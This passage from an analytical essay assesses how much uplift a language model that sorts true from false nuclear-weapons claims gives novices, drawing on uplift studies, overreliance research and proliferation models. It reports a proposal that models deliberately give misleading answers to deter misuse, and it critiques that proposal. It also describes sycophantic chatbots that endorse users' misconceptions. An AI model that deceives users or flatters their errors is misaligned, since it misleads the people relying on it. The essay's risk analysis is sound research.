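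Even a short summary could reveal sensitive information. If the NNSA announced that a publicly available model had sorted design claims with 95 percent accuracy, readers would know that they could trust the model's judgement on any design claim. A bad score would be safer to publish, but if the agency published only bad scores, people would infer that a model had scored well whenever the agency said nothing about it. The agency would therefore have to publish every score or none, and the no-comment rule already chooses silence when it comes to claims.

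## What sorting ability would change for a novice

The risk depends on what people do with a model's answers, which a test score does not measure. Analysts of misuse try to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available sources give. For sorting ability, this means comparing a novice who uses the model with one who has the same open literature but must decide alone which parts of it to believe.

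The uplift depends on how often the model is wrong and whether the novice can tell when it is. Three hypothetical models illustrate this. An accurate model nearly always separates true claims from false ones. A flagging model makes more mistakes but marks most of the claims it gets wrong as doubtful. An overconfident model makes as many mistakes as the flagging model but states every answer with the same confidence.

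Suppose a novice wants to list the places where the United States kept nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Some newspapers from October 1999 reported Iceland as a fact, and an overconfident model trained on them would do the same. A model that flags doubtful claims would also list Iceland but note that the name was a guess, so she could look for a correction. An accurate model would leave Iceland out.

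### A task that rests on 20 claims

Most projects depend on more than one claim, so small error rates compound. A hypothetical task might fail if the novice is wrong about any of 20 claims. If she is right about each claim with probability *a*, and her errors are independent, she is right about all of them with probability *a*²⁰. That is about 12 percent at 90 percent accuracy and about 82 percent at 99 percent accuracy.

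With a flagging model, the user also gets a chance to repair mistakes. If the model is right with probability *a*, and its warnings let her fix a share *f* of its errors, the chance that all *n* claims end up right is

(1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*))ⁿ.

If the model is 90 percent accurate and the novice fixes four in five of its errors, she ends up right about 98 percent of the claims. Her chance of being right about all 20 is 67 percent.

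| What the novice relies on | Accuracy per claim, after any fixes | Average number wrong out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open literature alone | 80% | 4 | 1% |
| Overconfident model | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| Flagging model | 98% | 0.4 | 67% |
| Accurate model | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

All the accuracy figures are invented, including the 80 percent for the novice alone, because nobody has published a measurement of how well novices sort the nuclear literature.

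On these figures, the flagging model is nearly as useful as the accurate one, although it makes ten times as many mistakes before the user steps in. Anyone relying on a model's errors to limit misuse therefore has to consider its calibration as well as its accuracy. Some newer models are better calibrated than older ones, at least when spotting invented citations.

Even the overconfident model multiplies this novice's chances by about ten. But a model can be more accurate than its user and still leave her worse off if she stops checking. Suppose she is right about 85 percent of claims on a first reading and is suspicious enough to catch and fix half of her mistakes. She gets all 20 claims right about 21 percent of the time. If she instead trusts an overconfident model that is 90 percent accurate, her chance drops to 12 percent.

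### Where the calculation fails

Many tasks can still succeed despite a mistake. If this one tolerated a single wrong claim, 90 percent accuracy would be enough 39 percent of the time instead of 12 percent.

Claims also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is 99 percent accurate on 16 routine claims and 54 percent accurate on four hard ones. Its average is still 90 percent, but it gets all 20 right only about 7 percent of the time. An average score is therefore a poor guide to performance on a task that depends on a few disputed claims.

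The assumption that errors are independent is the least realistic one, because authors in the open literature copy one another. Correlated errors can improve the novice's odds. If the 20 claims fall into five groups of four, and the model is always right or wrong about a whole group, it sorts all 20 correctly 59 percent of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same as before, but they are concentrated in fewer attempts.

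However, copied errors are also the hardest to flag, because a model often gives them high confidence. If the warnings let the user fix only two in five errors instead of four in five, the flagging model's figure falls from 67 percent to 29 percent, even if the errors are independent.

False warnings also lower a novice's chance of success. If the model marks a fifth of its right answers as doubtful, and she rejects one in ten of those, her chance of getting everything right falls from 67 to 46 percent. Even when a warning is correct, she still has to find the right answer, which may not be public.

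The work itself may also expose mistakes. Suppose the overconfident model's user can find and fix half of the remaining errors in each round of work. Her chance of having everything right rises from 12 to 36 percent after one round and to 60 percent after two. The errors then delay her and add expense but may not stop her.

This only works if a failure shows which claim was wrong. If two of the 20 claims are false and the novice learns only that something failed, any of 190 pairs could be the false ones. Some work also gives little feedback. Even the highly skilled Nth Country physicists never saw their design tested.

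### Whether novices notice wrong answers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether novices notice a model's errors about nuclear weapons, but they often miss errors on other subjects. In a study reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with help from an AI system called Theta. They were right 67 percent of the time when Theta was right and 25 percent of the time when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, they were also slightly more confident, asked fewer follow-up questions and spent about eight seconds less on each question.

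People may have overlooked these errors because their intuitions were wrong in the same way. If so, a model's mistakes would be most persuasive where they match a popular myth.

People also judge answers by their appearance. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, features that can hide factual errors. An answer with invented sources, like those ChatGPT gave for Pan's nonexistent fuel plant, would score well by that standard.

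*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted misinformation in a model's responses and measured how much of it ended up in people's work. Those who accepted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the response and then work more independently. Those who accepted a lot kept going back to the model's responses. The experiment doesn't show that these habits caused the difference, since people who knew more to begin with may also have worked more independently.

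A novice may not notice when a chatbot endorses her mistaken beliefs. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and Kazemitabaar (2025) gave novices a problem to solve with one of two chatbots. One was highly sycophantic and endorsed the user's misconceptions, while the other corrected them. Novices relied on the sycophantic chatbot in unhelpful ways in 47.4 percent of interactions, compared with 3 percent for the other. Only the chatbot that corrected novices significantly improved their performance, but they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent did not notice the sycophancy. A novice who already believed in red mercury might therefore be as satisfied with a chatbot that agreed with her as with one that corrected her.

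The flagging model also depends on users understanding its warnings. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. Models often pushed back indirectly or mixed objections with agreement. The 67 percent in the 20-claim example assumes much clearer warnings than these.

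Training might help people use such warnings. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught users which kinds of question a model tended to fail on. The users became better at anticipating its errors, but the answers they produced with the model did not become more accurate. Such training also depends on knowing where the model fails, which for nuclear claims would require the missing answer key.

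The most relevant study of knowledge tasks is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Biology novices answered difficult questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while the others had only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. It also improved calibration, but not enough to make it good. When novices said they were 100 percent confident, those with models scored only about 45 percent on average, compared with about 35 percent for those without.

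About 83 percent of the novices with models tried to verify outputs, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking did not always help, because a novice can also reject a right answer. On one set of questions, people using models scored 42 percent, while a model working alone scored 61 percent. Novices who deferred more to the models did better. Deferring made sense on these questions because the models were right more often than the users, but it would hurt on questions where a model had learned a widely copied mistake.

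The written tasks in this study had only ten participants, so the figures are uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger laboratory trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without models for eight weeks. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials the participants needed. People with models requested their first materials sooner than those without but chose the right ones at similar rates, so they seem to have acted on wrong answers without recognizing them.

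They got feedback from the work because they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. The users seem to have learned some distrust from experience, but someone can distrust a model in general without being able to identify which of its answers are wrong. The researchers suggest that novices may lack the background to recognize a bad answer or to know what to ask next.

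Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones make fewer mistakes. That makes an unaided model more useful, but users may also check its answers less when errors are rare.

### Error as a limit on misuse

If novices miss many of a language model's wrong answers, those errors may stop some dangerous projects. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, the nonproliferation researcher Ian Stewart (2024) counted hallucination among the "built-in" limits on misuse. He thought it would be foolhardy to rely on a language model for any critical task, and noted that developers had not trained models to produce working designs or given them much specialist insight.

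The best argument for treating error as protection is that nobody has to enforce it. Stewart notes that anyone running an open model can leave off the filter that blocks dangerous answers, but the errors a model has learned remain unless someone trains them out. Even a modest error rate can have a large effect, as in the 20-claim example.

Stewart warned that these built-in limits could disappear, perhaps rapidly, as models improved, so he recommended deliberate safeguards as well. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make models more accurate, and customers who want better answers about history or engineering are asking for some of the improvements that would weaken the limits. Retrieval, one of the changes Stewart anticipated, is now routine.

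Stewart also asks whether a model does anything new or only repackages information that people could find online. He thought that help with outlining a production process would add little, because the information was probably already in books and on the web. But a model that sorted this information well could provide uplift to a reader who can't tell which parts are true, even if every sentence it produced was already public.

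Zhang and colleagues suggest that deliberately giving plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusing. A determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who is misled pursues an approach that fails. Their experiment did not test this, because it compared people with and without models.

Having a model give deliberately false answers resembles Operation Merlin, in which the CIA sent Iran flawed blueprints, and it has similar problems. An expert may spot the flaw, and a false answer may reach the wrong person. Users who learned that a developer did this would also have reason to doubt its model's honest answers. A model that flags errors would lose much of its value, because its warnings, or their absence, might be part of the deception.

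### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some scholars doubt that better information would get a novice very far. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that weapons work depends on skills that people acquire by doing it. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and copied. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly." The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people who can do it could not explain.

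If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a novice's lack of skill matters more than her inability to sort true claims from false ones. A perfect sorter could give her every true sentence in the open literature without giving her the skill to use them. The newspaper summary of their paper, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, offers a historical test. Soviet scientists had a detailed account of the first American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and several British scientists had worked on the bomb themselves. Both countries set out to copy it, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

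These cases are suggestive, but they don't isolate tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Its scientists also couldn't be sure that the spies' reports were genuine, so some of the delay may have come from sorting reliable claims from false ones.

Interviews with American weapons designers also support the argument. The designers insisted that their work still required human judgment, even with very large computer programs, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if such people died without training successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons. But they concede that their research does not rule out a crude device made reasonably quickly by people willing to take shortcuts. Their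 strongest evidence comes from large national programs, and it may not apply to a group with lower standards.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a later essay by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, takes a more moderate position. Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge probably doesn't stop a program, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The delay is still valuable because it gives other governments time to notice and respond. He also argues that tacit knowledge changes over time. Copying DNA once required a technician with "golden hands," but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. If equipment and software replace enough of this skill, explicit instructions become more useful, and so does the ability to tell which instructions are right.

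A novice who could sort reliable claims from erroneous ones would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. Drawing on those interviews, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that getting enough of either material is the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon.

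Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of overcoming the barriers of skill and materials if all her information is correct, and fails if any of it is wrong. Her chance of success is about 0.12 percent with the overconfident model and about 0.82 percent with the accurate one. The accurate model therefore makes success nearly seven times as likely, but raises her chance by less than one percentage point. People worried about sorting can point to the relative increase, and people who think materials and skill matter most can point to the small absolute one. Their disagreement is partly about how many people would try and how bad one success would be. If the novice has no way of getting the materials, her chance is zero with either model.

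### If AI speeds up design work

Other researchers expect AI to lower the skill barrier itself. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that companies will keep improving general models at mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those abilities, and that some of this competence will apply to weapons work even if no developer wants it to. They think AI could reduce the need for tacit knowledge, and that in the worst case leading systems might rival whole design teams within a few years.

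They built a mathematical model of a race between states that try to hide weapons programs and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that try to find them. *P*(*t*) stands for the ability to hide a program at time *t*, and *D*(*t*) for the ability to detect one. The difference,

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*),

is their Relative Advantage Index. It starts at 20 − 50, or −30, which gives detectors a comfortable lead. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, because even superb design software can't remove the physical limits on materials. *D* rises in two steps, since governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis.

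The expected number of undetected attempts over *T* years is

*R*(*T*) = ∫ *λ*(*t*)[1 − Pr(*Dₜ*)] d*t*, from 0 to *T*,

where *λ* is the rate of attempts, initially one every 20 years, and Pr(*Dₜ*) is the chance of detecting one. While detectors are well ahead, they catch nearly everything. Once they fall well behind, their chance of catching an attempt drops to 10 percent. Almost all the risk therefore builds up after the hiders take the lead, at about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045 undetected attempts a year.

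In the slowest of three scenarios, AI progress levels off and the hiders take the lead after about six years. The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is then 0.17, which gives a 16 percent chance of at least one. In the fastest scenario, the hiders take the lead after about one year and the chance is 33 percent, or 76 percent if more states try once they expect to get away with it. A large early investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario, but barely reduces it in the fastest unless more states are tempted to try.

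The model has no variable for wrong AI output. Allison and Herzog mention in their introduction that AI models can be less reliable than human researchers, and add in a note that people still need to review complex, high-stakes work. Leaving out error is defensible in a model of states, which can employ engineers to do that review, but it means the percentages can't be applied to a novice.

If wrong output delayed the date when hiders take the lead, each year of delay would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts in their calculation by about 0.045. Wrong output could also make programs easier to detect, because false starts take time and leave traces. *R* counts undetected attempts whether or not the resulting weapon would work, so if only a share *q* of them would succeed technically, the expected number of successes would be *qR*. Sorting ability would affect *q*, but probably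 much less for a state with good engineers than for a novice.

The paper also contains a harmless example of an error that becomes apparent in use. Its first formula for the chance of detection has a reversed sign, which makes detection more likely as the hiders pull ahead. A later version of the formula has the correct sign and matches the published results. A reader who used the first formula would find that faster AI made undetected attempts rarer, and would probably realize that something was wrong. The error reached print even though Allison and Herzog had used OpenAI's o3 to help check their derivations and had reviewed its output themselves.

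Allison and Herzog also report a more optimistic view from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who thinks that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programs, as they have in the past. They reply that AI is different because so many people already use it at work, and compare these users to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison shows that civilian skills can transfer quickly when the tool is similar in both settings, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear work, where hobbyists would have no materials to practice on.

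The experts NTI interviewed disagreed more about the size of the change than its direction. Several worried that AI and advanced manufacturing together could make it easier to produce weapons materials in secret. Shaw and colleagues add that AI might make tacit knowledge more accessible or speed up research by identifying dead ends. Identifying dead ends is a form of sorting, and it could save a program some of the trial and error that Dennis expects to slow it down. But the interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise.

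The NTI study deliberately left out the question of whether AI could help low-capability actors get nuclear weapons, so it offers little evidence about novices. A model that sorts claims reliably may be most useful to a group with money, some technical training and a possible source of materials, but nobody experienced enough to judge which publications to trust. It would be less useful to a novice, who has no materials, or to an established weapons program, whose staff can check claims themselves.
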